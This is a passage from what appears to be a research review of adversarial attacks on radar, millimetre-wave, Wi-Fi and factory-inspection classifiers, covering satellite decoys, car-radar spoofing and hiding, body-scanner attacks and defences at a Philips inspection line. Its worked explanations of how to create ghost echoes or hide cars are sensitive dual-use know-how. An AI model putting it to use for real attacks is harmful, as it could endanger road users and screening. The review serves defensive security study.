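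RAND's other objection is that reflectors attract attention. A bright spot in a radar image usually means something man-made, and simple software can find it without a trained model. An operator might then send a camera to look, or ask an analyst. Lemeire and colleagues argue instead that the attacker has less need to be subtle, because people find SAR images hard to read and the user therefore probably relies on software.

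Both points are partly right, because they concern different tasks. Telling one armoured vehicle from another in a radar image takes special training, and an analyst may not notice that an extra spot has changed a label, whereas noticing a bright dot in an empty desert takes almost no training. Which point matters more depends on the surroundings, since another bright spot would mean little in a town full of walls and pavements that form natural corners. Reflectors are therefore better suited to disguising something the operator can already see than to hiding it.

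### Ships, fishing and sanctions

The same applies even more strongly at sea. Peng and colleagues say SAR recognition helps to monitor smuggling, piracy and illegal fishing, among other things. A steel ship usually stands out against dark water, and a reflector makes it stand out more. Yachts carry small reflectors so that larger ships will see them on radar. A smuggler who bolted reflectors to a boat would make it easier for the coastguard to find, unless the detector had learned to ignore unusually bright objects.

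Decoys and false identities are more plausible. At the frequency used by Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites, about 5.4 GHz, a square-plated reflector with an edge of one metre has a peak radar cross-section of about 12,000 square metres. In images with pixels 10 metres wide, a 15-metre fishing boat is little more than a bright spot, so a reflector on a buoy could pass for one. Imitating a 250-metre tanker would take a long row of reflectors. On a real ship, added reflectors might make a classifier mistake a fishing vessel for a cargo vessel. But waves would constantly tilt the reflectors, and the precise positions computed for a parked vehicle would make little difference in such coarse images.

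The attacks on ship models so far do not answer this question. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) attacked ship detectors with patches in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, but they used optical images. The SAR reflector studies used land vehicles.

The well-documented methods of evasion at sea are much simpler. Most large commercial ships have to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts their identity and position. Crews fishing illegally or carrying sanctioned oil have switched it off or made it report a false position. Others have used false flags and papers, or transferred cargo to another ship at sea. None of these methods hides a ship from a radar satellite. Monitoring services use SAR partly because it shows ships whose transponders are silent, and because a reported position is suspicious if the radar shows no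 ship there.

A decoy would be most useful when combined with a false AIS position, because the radar image would then appear to confirm that position. The decoy would have to look large enough to pass for the claimed ship and be in place when the satellite passed. The real ship would still appear at its true location, as a vessel without a transponder signal. Hiding it would require weakening its echo or transmitting false radar signals, which is a different kind of attack.

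A tanker operator evading sanctions has a far stronger motive to deceive satellites than a homeowner with an undeclared pool. Suppose a tanker carries a million barrels of sanctioned oil, and buyers demand a discount of $10 a barrel. Making the cargo look legitimate would be worth up to $10 million on one voyage. A set of reflectors would cost almost nothing by comparison, but so does switching off a transponder or forging a certificate, and crews already know that those methods can work. They would have a reason to use reflectors only if radar checks began to stop ships that had passed every other check.

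If a detector misses an illegal fishing vessel, the coastal state loses licence fees and fines, and local crews lose part of their catch. If a screening service fails to spot a sanctioned cargo, the bank or insurer that relied on it may be penalised and lose the business. Decoys waste patrol time. A patrol ship or aircraft may spend hours travelling to a buoy when it could be checking somewhere else, and the attacker may have wanted only to divert it.

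The next satellite pass can help check a label on a building or a cleared forest, but it is less useful for ships. By then the ship may be hundreds of kilometres away, and nobody can be sure that a new bright spot is the same vessel. The operator needs another source from nearly the same time, such as an optical image or a patrol report. Without one, a wrong label can also harm an honest shipowner, who may lose a charter or insurance cover while proving where the ship was.

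## Road and screening radar with false or missing echoes

A car's radar measures what is ahead many times a second, and the car may brake on the result before the driver notices a problem, whereas someone who checks ships by satellite has hours to compare a radar image with other sources. Car radar commonly uses a frequency of 77 GHz, with waves about four millimetres long, so engineers call it millimetre-wave radar. Carmakers use it for cruise control and emergency braking because it works in fog and darkness. Millimetre waves also pass through clothing, so airports use them to look for weapons on passengers.

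### Distance from a difference in frequency

Like the satellite radars, a car's radar sends chirps whose frequency rises steadily. It listens while it transmits and compares each echo with the signal that it is sending at that moment. The echo left the radar slightly earlier, when the frequency was lower, so the two differ. The farther away the object is, the larger the difference. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, derive the relationship, which gives the distance R as:

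R = c · f / (2S)

Here c is the speed of light, f is the difference in frequency and S is the sweep rate, meaning how fast the chirp's frequency rises. The 2 is there because the wave travels to the object and back.

Suppose the frequency of a radar's signal rises by 10 MHz every microsecond and a car is 60 metres ahead. The echo takes 0.4 microseconds to return, and in that time the outgoing signal rises by 4 MHz. The radar measures this difference, f, and calculates a distance of 60 metres. If a device delays the echo by another 0.1 microseconds, f grows to 5 MHz and the car appears to be 75 metres away, because the delay has the same effect on f as a longer journey. Each extra nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres to the calculated distance.

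The radar measures an object's speed from a series of chirps. If the object moves between chirps, the phase of its echo shifts slightly. The rate of that shift is the Doppler frequency, about 500 hertz for each metre per second at 77 GHz.

Software then picks out the echoes that stand out from the background. These steps don't use a trained model, but some newer systems then pass a map of the echoes to a neural network to distinguish cars from pedestrians. An attack can cause errors in the measurement, the network's output or both.

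### False echoes from a transmitter

The most direct way to create a ghost, an object that isn't there, is to send the radar chirps that it mistakes for echoes. These chirps are hard to time accurately enough. In the example above, chirps that start one microsecond late put the ghost 150 metres too far away. Vennam, Jain and colleagues point out in *mmSpoof* that earlier attacks relied on knowing the radar's settings in advance, and either assumed perfect synchronisation or achieved it by wiring the two devices together. On a road, few attackers could know the settings or synchronise with the radar so precisely.

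*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) describes what its researchers believed were the first truly wireless attacks on car radars at 76 to 78 GHz. They made several moving ghost objects appear at angles they chose, and used noise to hide real objects from the radar.

Noise can hide an object because the radar sets its detection threshold relative to the background. Suppose it reports only echoes at least ten times as strong as the signals from neighbouring distances. It would detect a car whose echo is 30 times the background. If an attacker's noise raises the background fivefold, the car's echo and the noise together are only seven times the new background, and the radar ignores the car. A radar can recognise ordinary jamming as a fault because it drowns out everything, but noise confined to a few distances leaves the rest of the scene intact.

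*MadRadar* removed the need to know the radar's settings in advance. Its system estimates them in real time from the signals it receives, then adds, removes or moves objects in the victim's view. The researchers call the attack black-box, meaning here that the attacker doesn't know beforehand how the radar sends its chirps. The attack doesn't use a substitute model. They demonstrated it with a prototype built around a software-defined radio, a general-purpose transmitter and receiver controlled by a program. Equipment precise enough for such attacks typically costs thousands of dollars.

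These attacks exploit the sensor, so retraining a model wouldn't correct the measurement. The radar can counter them by changing its chirps unpredictably or by pausing briefly, since any "echo" that arrives during a pause must come from another transmitter.

### A reflector that alters the echo

mmSpoof gets around the pauses by sending back the radar's own signal. The device receives each chirp, shifts its frequency and returns it amplified. When the radar pauses, so does the false echo, and when the radar changes its chirps, the false echo changes with them. The attacker no longer has to synchronise anything.

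A reflector that only delayed the signal could make a car look farther away but never nearer, because it can't return a chirp before receiving it. Shifting the frequency removes that limit. In the earlier example, the echo from 60 metres is 4 MHz lower than the outgoing signal. If the device raises the echo's frequency by 2 MHz, the difference shrinks to 2 MHz and the radar calculates 30 metres. Making the car look nearer is more useful to an attacker who wants to make another car brake.

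A convincing ghost also needs a plausible speed, because a radar can check whether an object's distance changes at the rate its speed implies. A large frequency shift changes the ghost's apparent speed as well as its distance, so Vennam and colleagues added a small second shift to correct the speed. The radar they attacked operates at 24 GHz, where an extra 160 hertz changes the apparent speed by one metre per second but moves the ghost in the example by only about two millimetres. They also adjusted the strength of the echo, since a car at 30 metres returns 16 times as much power as the same car at 60 metres.

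The team tested the device outdoors on a commercial radar mounted on a vehicle. It worked at up to 100 metres, whether the vehicles were stationary or moving. The hardware consisted of commercial parts, including steerable antennas and a software-defined radio, so it is "passive" only in the sense that it makes no chirps of its own. The same physics applies to the many newer car radars that work at 76 to 81 GHz, but an attacker would need different components.

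The ghost's one built-in weakness is that it appears in the direction of the device, and the vehicle carrying the device still returns its ordinary echo. UC San Diego's *Team develops new attacker device to improve autonomous car safety* suggests that a high-resolution radar could help identify that true echo, with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as a backup. It also proposes that drivers could mount the device on the back of their cars so that a tailgater's car detects a slowing vehicle and brakes, although this would mean running the attack on a public road, even if the motive were safety.

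### Metal tiles that hide a parked car

*TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the neural network that does not interfere with the radar's measurement. The attack needs no electronics, only small objects covered with metal tiles, each about three centimetres square and tilted at its own angle. A tile returns a strong echo if it faces the radar and reflects most of the wave elsewhere if it faces away. Corner reflectors used against satellite radar always work by adding a bright spot, but these tiles strengthen the echo in some places and weaken it in others, until the network no longer recognises the pattern as a car.

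In physical tests, two such objects hid a parked car from an approaching vehicle's radar detector with a 93% success rate. Each object cost about $10 to make. Thin paper posters, which millimetre waves pass through, disguised them as signs on the car. Zhu and colleagues report that the same objects worked against different backgrounds. The objects stayed fixed relative to the car, which makes this easier than hiding a car from a drone that keeps changing height and angle.

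The radar records the tiles accurately in this case. A conventional detector that looks only for strong echoes may well still report something large and metallic ahead. Operators can also retrain a network on cars with such tiles. Zhu and colleagues found that the transmitter attacks of the time didn't effectively fool neural networks, even though they changed the radar's raw measurements. That is plausible, because a network trained on the full echo pattern of cars could learn to ignore a single false point. *MadRadar* measured its attack's effect on the points a radar reports, so its success doesn't contradict this finding.

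Hiding a car from radar can cause a collision even if the radar picks it up before impact. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop. If its radar first reports the obstacle at 40 metres, and neither the driver nor another sensor reacts sooner, the car hits it at about 52 kilometres an hour even if it brakes at once. Scattered earlier detections may not help much because, as with the aerial vehicle detectors, software that requires several in a row would usually discard them.

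### False images in a body scanner

The screening systems at airports produce pictures instead of a list of distances. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, studied scanners that work like a satellite radar at arm's length. An antenna moves across a flat area in front of the target, and software combines the echoes from all its positions into an image. The attacker's transmitter is near the target and adds a false signal at each position. A program chooses the strength and phase of these signals to minimise:

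‖attacked image − wanted image‖² + λ‖w‖²

The list w holds the chosen strengths and phases, and the weight λ keeps the transmitter's power down. The program follows gradients, as in the attacks on classifiers, but it works backwards through the software that forms the image. The image is already false before any person or model processes it, so this is mainly an attack on the sensor.

The attack is white-box and makes strong assumptions, namely that the attacker knows the scanner's position, timing and signal at every moment and can observe or reproduce the echoes it receives. Dorje and colleagues tested five classical and five neural-network methods of forming the image on ten objects. In one test the attacker tried to produce a blank image, and in another an image of a different object. The table gives averages, with similarity reaching 1 for identical images and power measured relative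 to the scanner's own signal.

| Aim | Method of forming the image | Similarity to the true image | Similarity to the attacker's image | Attack power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the object | Classical | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Hide the object | Neural network | 0.18 | 0.57 | 4.6 |
| Swap the object | Classical | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Swap the object | Neural network | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.5 |

The neural networks resisted attack better than the classical methods, which is unusual in this field. When the attacker had only a tenth of the scanner's power, the hiding attack still worked on most of the classical methods. Across all five, the resulting images had an average similarity of 0.74 to the blank image and 0.19 to the true one. For the neural networks the figures were 0.17 and 0.59, so the object largely remained. One likely reason is that the simplest classical methods just add up the echoes,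 so a signal that cancels an echo also removes it from the image.

The comparison isn't quite even, however, because three of the five networks couldn't handle the measured signals and had to run on simulated ones. One network, which needed 12.5 times the scanner's power, also accounts for much of the average of 4.6 times. The other four needed between 1.6 and 4.9 times.

This study simulated its attacks using real signals recorded with two small commercial radars, and did not fool a working airport scanner. One of the radars scanned a 25-centimetre square from 31,250 positions, with the target 23 centimetres away. The team couldn't run the attacks live because inexpensive radars don't stay synchronised closely enough and a single image can take hours. An airport scanner takes seconds, and an attacker would have to match the echoes from a passenger, who never stands exactly the same way twice.

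A blank image would also alert staff. The study's targets were single objects, but if a scanner showed nothing where a passenger was standing, staff would repeat the scan or search the passenger by hand. The same applies to the study's cruder attack, in which random signals at ten times the scanner's power wiped out most of the image. A smuggler would need a normal image of the same body without the weapon, which is closer to the swapping test. If that worked, the scanner would miss the weapon, though a separate metal detector would still catch a steel one. Dorje and colleagues suggest that scanners could vary their signals at random, so that an attacker can't synchronise with them, or check whether the echoes from successive positions are consistent.

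### Replaying a recorded event

In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) attacked Wi-Fi sensing, which detects people by the way they disturb the radio signals between two devices. They did not need to know how the victim's software processes its signals. Companies already sell home security products based on Wi-Fi sensing, and researchers have used it to measure breathing.

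A metasurface is a flat panel of many small reflectors. In the common design, each reflector switches between two states that reflect the wave in opposite phases. The attacker records the signal from a real event, such as a person walking, and trains a neural network to predict how each setting of the panel alters the signal at the victim's receiver. A program then searches for a sequence of settings that reproduces the recorded signal in an empty room.

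In one test, the attacker had no access to the victim's receiver and estimated the panel's effect with a nearby antenna. A classifier trained only on genuine recordings labeled 58% of the imitations as the activity the attacker intended, compared with 20% expected from guessing. An attacker who could overhear the unencrypted reports that Wi-Fi devices exchange about their signals deceived three published methods of measuring breathing.

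Kortz and colleagues call the imitations physical deepfakes and distinguish them from adversarial examples, which exploit a model's mistakes and so would fail against a perfect model. Training can't prevent a good enough replay from working, because it gives even a perfect model the same measurement as the real event. At 58%, the imitations are well short of that ideal. The attack also needs a panel in the room and assumes that nothing else moves, and the panel can't remove existing reflections from walls. Causing a false alarm in an empty house is therefore easier than hiding a burglar. The trials used Wi-Fi, whereas a roadside panel would face a radar moving past it at speed.

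### When a ghost makes a car brake

A false radar echo does no harm unless the car acts on it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers to find out when sensor errors affect a car's behaviour, in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*. ("SoK" means "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review.) They traced errors through the software that tracks objects, predicts their movements and plans the car's own, and they stress that fooling one component doesn't guarantee an effect on the whole vehicle.

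The worked example is a ghost vehicle created with false lidar returns. A ghost has to appear very close to cause hard braking directly, and ghosts within five metres are difficult to produce against modern lidar. A ghost farther away can be more effective if it moves and lasts for many frames. The tracking software then treats it as a vehicle, the prediction software projects a path for it that crosses the car's own, and the car brakes to avoid the predicted collision. A radar attack that controls both distance and speed, as mmSpoof does, seems well suited to producing such a ghost. The analysis doesn't cover cars in which a single network goes from the sensors to the steering, and these may react differently.

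Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, which the owners of the two cars and their insurers pay for first. If the radar was at fault, they may try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It is harder to see how an attacker would profit, because fraudsters can stage rear-end collisions for insurance money without radio equipment, by braking sharply in front of another driver. A missed obstacle is more likely than needless braking to injure someone. The relative importance of safety and money is different in the other settings.

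All these results come from researchers' trials and simulations, and none documents an attack on an ordinary road user. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) cites 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that count includes crashes from all causes. Metal tiles would remain on the parked car as evidence, but an attack with a transmitter would be hard to recognise afterwards. A false echo leaves nothing on the road, the car's log may show only an ordinary detection, and automatic brakes sometimes engage when nothing is there, even without an attack.

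### Cameras and lidar as a check on radar

Most researchers' first answer to radar deception is sensor fusion, which combines the radar with cameras, lidar or both. Fusion prevents only some errors, and which ones depends on how the car resolves disagreements between sensors. If a car with one radar and one camera brakes whenever either detects an obstacle, a false radar echo is enough to stop it. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, a false radar echo alone can't stop it, but an attacker can make it miss a real obstacle by hiding the obstacle from the radar. With three sensors and a majority vote, an attacker has to deceive two of them to cause either error.

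Real systems weigh their sensors in more complicated ways and may rely on the wrong one. If mmSpoof makes a car 60 metres away appear on radar at 30 metres, the camera still detects a car in that direction. A single camera estimates distance less precisely than radar does, so there is some reason for the software to use the radar's figure. Lidar measures distance directly and would show the car at 60 metres.

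Khan and colleagues examined 48 studies of attacks on automated vehicles. Sixteen proposed combining sensors, known as fusion, as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question. Only seven attacked a system that uses fusion, and three of those deceived just one of its sensors. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests. The belief that fusion is safe is therefore based more on the general appeal of redundancy than on experiments.

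Of the seven, *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) is the most direct evidence against that belief. It describes objects that affect camera, lidar and radar at the same time, so an attacker doesn't need a separate device for each sensor. On a real test vehicle, two small objects kept another vehicle continuously hidden from all three sensors. Like the tiles that fooled radar alone, the objects were cheap to make.

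Khan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they pasted pictures of pedestrians into a car's camera images and added matching points to its lidar data. They report that the fusion software accepted the false pedestrians as real. This is not very surprising, since a car should brake when two sensors give consistent evidence of a pedestrian. Creating that evidence on a road is harder, because the attacker must make a laser projection and false lidar returns coincide in position and to within tens of milliseconds. Khan and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this is possible in all conditions.

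Fusion is weakest in bad weather, because fog and heavy rain blind cameras and weaken lidar. The car then relies mainly on radar, and its other sensors provide little data to contradict a ghost or reveal a hidden car. Few studies have tested attacks in such conditions. A manufacturer could make the car slow down gently whenever its sensors disagree or drop out. This shortens the stopping distance if the obstacle is real, and is less likely than hard braking to cause a rear-end collision if it isn't. An attacker could still use ghosts to delay traffic, but would find it harder to cause a crash.

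## Attacks on part classifiers in the Philips factory tests

In tests with parts from a Philips factory, changes to the image files cut one classifier's accuracy from over 90% to under 30%. Classifiers can become very accurate in a factory because conditions there can vary much less than they do for cameras and radar on a road. The owner of an inspection station chooses the camera, the lighting and the distance to the part, and every picture shows the same kind of object.

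### From the camera to the reject gate

Philips makes shavers, baby bottles and soothers in Drachten, the Netherlands. *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) describes the station that checks the logos on the company's products. The printer applies a logo and triggers a camera. Lamps and a reflecting box give every picture the same light. A neural network on a factory server then classifies the picture as good, double print or interrupted print. Good products go on to assembly, and the line discards the others.

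Staff train the network on a second server, using old pictures collected there, and copy the finished file to the factory server by hand. An attacker could target the camera or either server. Anastasiou and colleagues assume the attacker gets in through a weakness in the factory's computer systems.

The researchers used two sets of pictures. One shows 3,564 printed logos, 2,700 of them good. The other shows 592 decorative caps from shaver heads: 203 good ones, 198 with flow lines and 191 with marks. The researchers call both sets representative of what the line produced over a period of time. That is hard to believe of the caps, because about two in three are faulty and few factories would keep running a line with that defect rate.

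The work was part of STAR, an EU-funded research project on AI in manufacturing. The work's best-known figures are for a different product, the upper part of a baby's soother, where a defect could harm an infant. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) reports these figures and refers to the 2022 paper for details. But the 2022 paper covers only caps and logos, and neither paper states how many soother pictures the team used or how much the attacks could change them.

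### Four attacks on a soother classifier

The team took its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library. Two of them, the one-step gradient attack and PGD, change the input within a fixed limit to raise the model's error as much as possible.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model mislabel it. It treats the model as linear near the current image, moves the image to the nearest border with another label, and repeats this until the label changes. NewtonFool lowers the model's confidence in its current answer in small steps, which it calculates with Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated approximation.

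The classifier correctly labelled between 93% and 98% of the unaltered soother pictures. DeepFool, the one-step attack and PGD each lowered its accuracy to below 30%, while NewtonFool lowered it only to 84%. If the model chose only between good and faulty, as the project's description suggests, random guessing would have been more accurate than the model under the three stronger attacks.

The 84% may be due more to a weak attack than to a robust model. NewtonFool stopped after five steps in the tests on caps and logos, and it hardly affected the logo pictures either. A longer run might have done more damage.

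The other settings in the 2022 paper favored the attacker. The researchers scaled their pictures so that black was 0 and white was 1, and let PGD change each pixel by up to 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels out of 255. The attacks on satellite change detection used a limit of two levels. The listed limit for the one-step attack is 1.0, enough to turn any pixel fully black or white. Yet Anastasiou and colleagues describe the one-step attack's visible effect on a logo as slight and PGD's as heavy noise. The limits suggest the opposite, so at least one listed setting probably doesn't match the pictures.

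If the soother tests used similar limits, they show that the classifier fails when an attacker can alter its input heavily, but not how well it would perform if the change were too small to see.

### What the filters could and couldn't undo

The team first tried four defences that clean up the picture before the classifier receives it. Against DeepFool, three of them worked.

| Defence | What it does to the picture | Accuracy under DeepFool |
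|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Rounds brightness to a limited number of levels | 98% |
| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail | 98% |
| Spatial smoothing | Evens out each pixel with its neighbours | 98% |
| Total variation minimisation | Rebuilds a smoother picture from some of the pixels | Not restored |

DeepFool is easy to undo because it stops as soon as the label changes. This leaves the altered picture just past the classifier's decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can restore the original label. In the tests on caps and logos, feature squeezing only rounded the picture to 256 brightness levels, as saving it to an ordinary image file also does. If the soother tests used the same setting, many of the DeepFool pictures would have stopped fooling the classifier as soon as the attacker saved them.

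All four filters failed against the one-step attack and PGD, which push a picture as far past the border as their limits allow. The best filter also depended on the product. Total variation minimisation failed on soothers under DeepFool, but in one of the tests on printed logos it recovered more accuracy than any other filter. Other factories that rely on filtering could have the same problem. *SHIELD-PCB* (Ghosh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) proposes filtering out adversarial examples before a model inspects printed circuit boards, but a filter that works in one test may fail against another attack or on another board.

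Both STAR papers prefer adversarial training because it was the only defence that helped against a wide range of attacks, so the factory doesn't have to guess which attack is coming and choose a filter to match. Rožanec and colleagues say only that the approach "seems robust", which is about as much as the tests can support. Anastasiou and colleagues apparently computed their attacks on the original model and then tested the retrained one on the same altered pictures. A serious attacker would compute new changes against the retrained model, and in Mądry and colleagues' tests such changes did far more damage than ones computed on an undefended copy.

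Anastasiou and colleagues also trained a model to predict both a picture's class and whether it had been attacked. It recognised PGD-attacked pictures of the caps well, but could not restore accuracy under NewtonFool or another family of attacks that makes small changes. This would be expected if the model was mostly recognising heavy noise.

A factory can also send pictures the model is unsure about to a person, as STAR proposes. This should catch many DeepFool pictures, because they lie just across a decision border, where the model is nearly undecided. PGD can make the model confidently wrong, and those pictures would never reach the inspector. Inspectors also get tired, and in STAR's experiments people labelled pictures less accurately as time went on.

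### A detector that should have worked

In a companion study, *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) tried to detect altered pictures before they reached the part classifier. They used 1,194 pictures of a decorative shaver part, some untouched and some altered with PGD. They described each picture in three ways: by features from a pretrained network, by a count of its grey levels, and by its structural similarity to a plain white picture.

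They then compared three methods. Logistic regression and CatBoost, which builds many small decision trees, learned from pictures labelled "attacked" or "not attacked". KMeans saw no labels and simply sorted the pictures into two groups of similar ones. The researchers based their score on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked picture above a random untouched one:

score = 2 · |0.5 − AUROC|

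Guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1. KMeans scored 1 in all nine tests, whichever description it used and whether the input was the whole picture or one of two cropped versions. The best score among the methods that had labels was 0.0228, equivalent to an AUROC of about 51%.

This result is strange because people can easily see the changes. Rožanec and colleagues remark that the algorithms don't detect what is evident to the human eye, but offer no explanation. The results can't be explained by the fact that clustering can sometimes find structure that a poorly chosen supervised model misses.

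The similarity measure normally gives one number per picture. If KMeans separates the pictures perfectly by that number, all the attacked pictures lie on one side of some value and all the untouched ones on the other. Logistic regression on a single number can only rank the pictures from low to high or from high to low, and either ranking would score 1 because the formula ignores direction. The reported scores are 0.0195 or less, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in training or scoring, such as matching labels to the wrong pictures, rather than a weakness of supervised learning.

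Another clustering method, DBSCAN, supports the view that the task was easy. It finds dense groups without being told how many there are, and treats everything else as outliers. Using the similarity measure, it formed two groups that matched the labels and left out at most one picture. Using grey levels, it formed one group and called 603 to 621 pictures outliers. This split agreed closely with the true labels, scoring between 0.90 and 0.96 on an index where 1 is perfect, though the researchers count it as a failure because there was only one group. Evidently, only one of the two kinds of picture had grey levels that were consistent from picture to picture.

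A check for heavy noise would still be useful on a line where nobody looks at the pictures. It could also be simple, since a threshold on one number would have been enough here. KMeans is a poor choice for the job because it always makes two groups, even from a batch that nobody has touched. Rožanec and colleagues leave open whether any of these methods would catch a faint change, and they plan to test attacks that people can't see.

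### Getting between the camera and the classifier

All the STAR attacks were digital, so the attacker needs access to the camera, its data link or a server. Someone who controls the factory server can change the result directly, so altering the image makes more sense for an attacker who can reach only the camera or its data link.

Such access is plausible. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes a tool that inserts false pictures, stripes or patches into a video stream that uses GigE Vision, a standard for sending camera images over a network. The researchers tested the tool on a vehicle, but GigE Vision is also common in factories. Their most distinctive defence randomly changes the width of the pictures and checks that the pictures received have the right width. It needs no change to the camera or to the software that interprets the pictures, so a factory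 could in principle add it to an existing line.

An attacker who can insert a whole picture doesn't need an adversarial example. Replaying an earlier picture of a perfect soother would deceive even a flawless classifier. To get faulty parts shipped without raising suspicion, the attacker would have to alter only the pictures of faulty parts. An attack that reversed every classification would also reject all the good parts, and staff would notice the overflowing reject bin. The attacker's device would therefore have to recognise faulty parts first, perhaps with a copy of the factory's own model.

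The device also has to keep up with the production line. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) reports that its steel-defect classifier takes 0.06 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as long as classifying a picture, so with such a model ten PGD steps would take nearly two seconds and the one-step attack about a fifth of a second. A graphics processor would be much faster but is harder to hide in a camera housing, while replaying a stored picture takes no computation.

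Attackers can also hide content using the transparency value that some image files store for each pixel, alongside its red, green and blue values. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, describe an image that software reads as a C if it ignores transparency, but that a person sees as an H against a white background. They tested such attacks on defect detection and other tasks, and report a detector for them with an AUROC of 99.8%. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated and Robust Vision System*, build a similar check into a rig that photographs screw threads. A missed crack in a thread can loosen a joint or make a seal fail.

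This attack is probably a small danger on a production line. Inspection cameras don't normally produce images with a transparency layer, so the factory could reject any image that has one. Training images are more vulnerable, because the person labeling them might see a good part while the model learns from a different image.

### The lamp, the sensor and the part itself

A physical attacker could change what the camera records without tampering with the data link. Most experiments of this kind have used everyday photographs, cars or barcodes rather than manufactured parts, but each suggests a way to attack an inspection station.

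Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used an LED lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice. Many cheap cameras record a picture one row at a time, so the changing light leaves stripes across it. They computed flicker patterns that made a photo classifier give the wrong label they chose in up to 84% of cases. In a factory, the attacker would have to replace or reprogram the station's lamp. Even then, the attack wouldn't work on the many industrial cameras that expose all rows at once to avoid distorting moving parts.

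*Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers* (2025) describes a laser system that projects a computed light pattern to make classifiers commit errors the attacker chooses, and it works with real cameras. The laser needs a clear path to the scene. A closed light box like the one in Drachten would block it, though Philips presumably installed that box for even lighting rather than security.

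Other attacks target the camera's electronics. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) used electromagnetic waves to change the brightness of individual pixels after the sensor had converted the light. The attack needed no line of sight and disrupted automatic barcode scanning, which factories and warehouses rely on. CCD sensors are now less common in new industrial cameras, so the result may not apply to them. *CamPI*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar effect through the camera's power supply, which a visiting technician could reach more easily than the sensor.

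Retraining can make a model less sensitive to such stripes, but it can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded properly. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) proposes checking the sensor instead. Many sensors have a few pixels covered to block light, which the camera uses as a reference for black. If their values vary unusually, something other than light is affecting the sensor. The paper reports high accuracy with several sensors and many attack conditions. The check wouldn't detect a flickering lamp or a laser, because their light reaches only the uncovered pixels.

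The last route is to alter the surface of the part itself. Printed patches failed outdoors when height, angle and light changed, but an inspection station holds all three constant. A pattern computed for one camera at one distance could therefore work better on a shaver cap than the outdoor patches did on a Jeep. Anastasiou and colleagues altered only image files, so they did not measure a success rate on real caps.

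The obvious suspect for a surface attack is a supplier whose customer inspects each delivery by camera, since the supplier has the parts and may know which batch is bad. But on a decorative part, a strange pattern is itself a defect, and a detector trained only on good parts might flag it. Polishing out a scratch or filling a dent is easier and may also fool the customer's staff. A computed pattern would suit a hidden surface, such as the inside of a casting, if nobody looks at it before assembly.

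### What an accuracy figure hides

The STAR papers report the damage as a fall in accuracy, the share of all pictures that the model labels correctly. Accuracy counts missed defects and false rejects equally, and it depends heavily on how many parts are faulty. In the logo collection, a model that passed every product would have 76% accuracy, although it would miss all 864 faulty prints. A model with 97% accuracy might make 100 errors. If these were all missed defects, more than one faulty print in nine would get through, but if they were all false rejects, the factory would only throw away 100 good products.

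The result for soothers has the same problem. An accuracy below 30% could mean that, under attack, the model passed nearly all the faulty soothers, rejected nearly all the good ones, or made many errors of both kinds. Passing faulty soothers could harm babies, while rejecting good ones would serve an attacker who wants to stop the line. To judge either danger, a factory needs to know the share of faulty parts that the model passes and the share of good parts that it rejects, each measured with and without the attack.

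Some high accuracies don't measure how well a classifier tells good parts from defective ones. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's classifier scored 99.26%, which would fit two mistakes in 270 test pictures, but it was sorting steel defects into six types. Every picture in the collection shows a defect, so the test couldn't show whether the classifier would miss a defect or reject a good strip. They say that they tested it on degraded pictures and that "robustness-aware" in their paper's title isn't a guarantee.

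When the classifier rejects a good part, the manufacturer loses the material and machine time that went into it, or an employee's time if somebody checks the rejects. The loss per part is usually small and easy to calculate, and a growing pile of rejects gives the factory a reason to investigate. If the rejects delay a delivery, the customer loses time as well.

The consequences of a missed defect depend on the product and on where the defect is found. If staff notice a crooked logo during final assembly, Philips has wasted the work done since printing. If a buyer notices it, the shop may have to handle a return. A defect in a shaver cap could also affect the shaver's safety, because the cap lies close to the skin. A defective soother could harm an infant, and the manufacturer may face a recall and claims from parents.

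In the steel industry, the loss from a missed surface defect often falls on another company, such as one that buys the strip from a mill and presses it into components. *TEEP-RCNN* (2026) cites industry estimates that surface defects account for a significant fraction of rejects and rework at this later stage, and points out that better inspection of the strip could also reduce recalls of the finished components. By the time a component is rejected, the buyer has paid for cutting, pressing and perhaps painting the steel. It can try to recover the money from the mill, but it has to show that the defect was there when the strip arrived.

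## Defect detectors trained only on good parts

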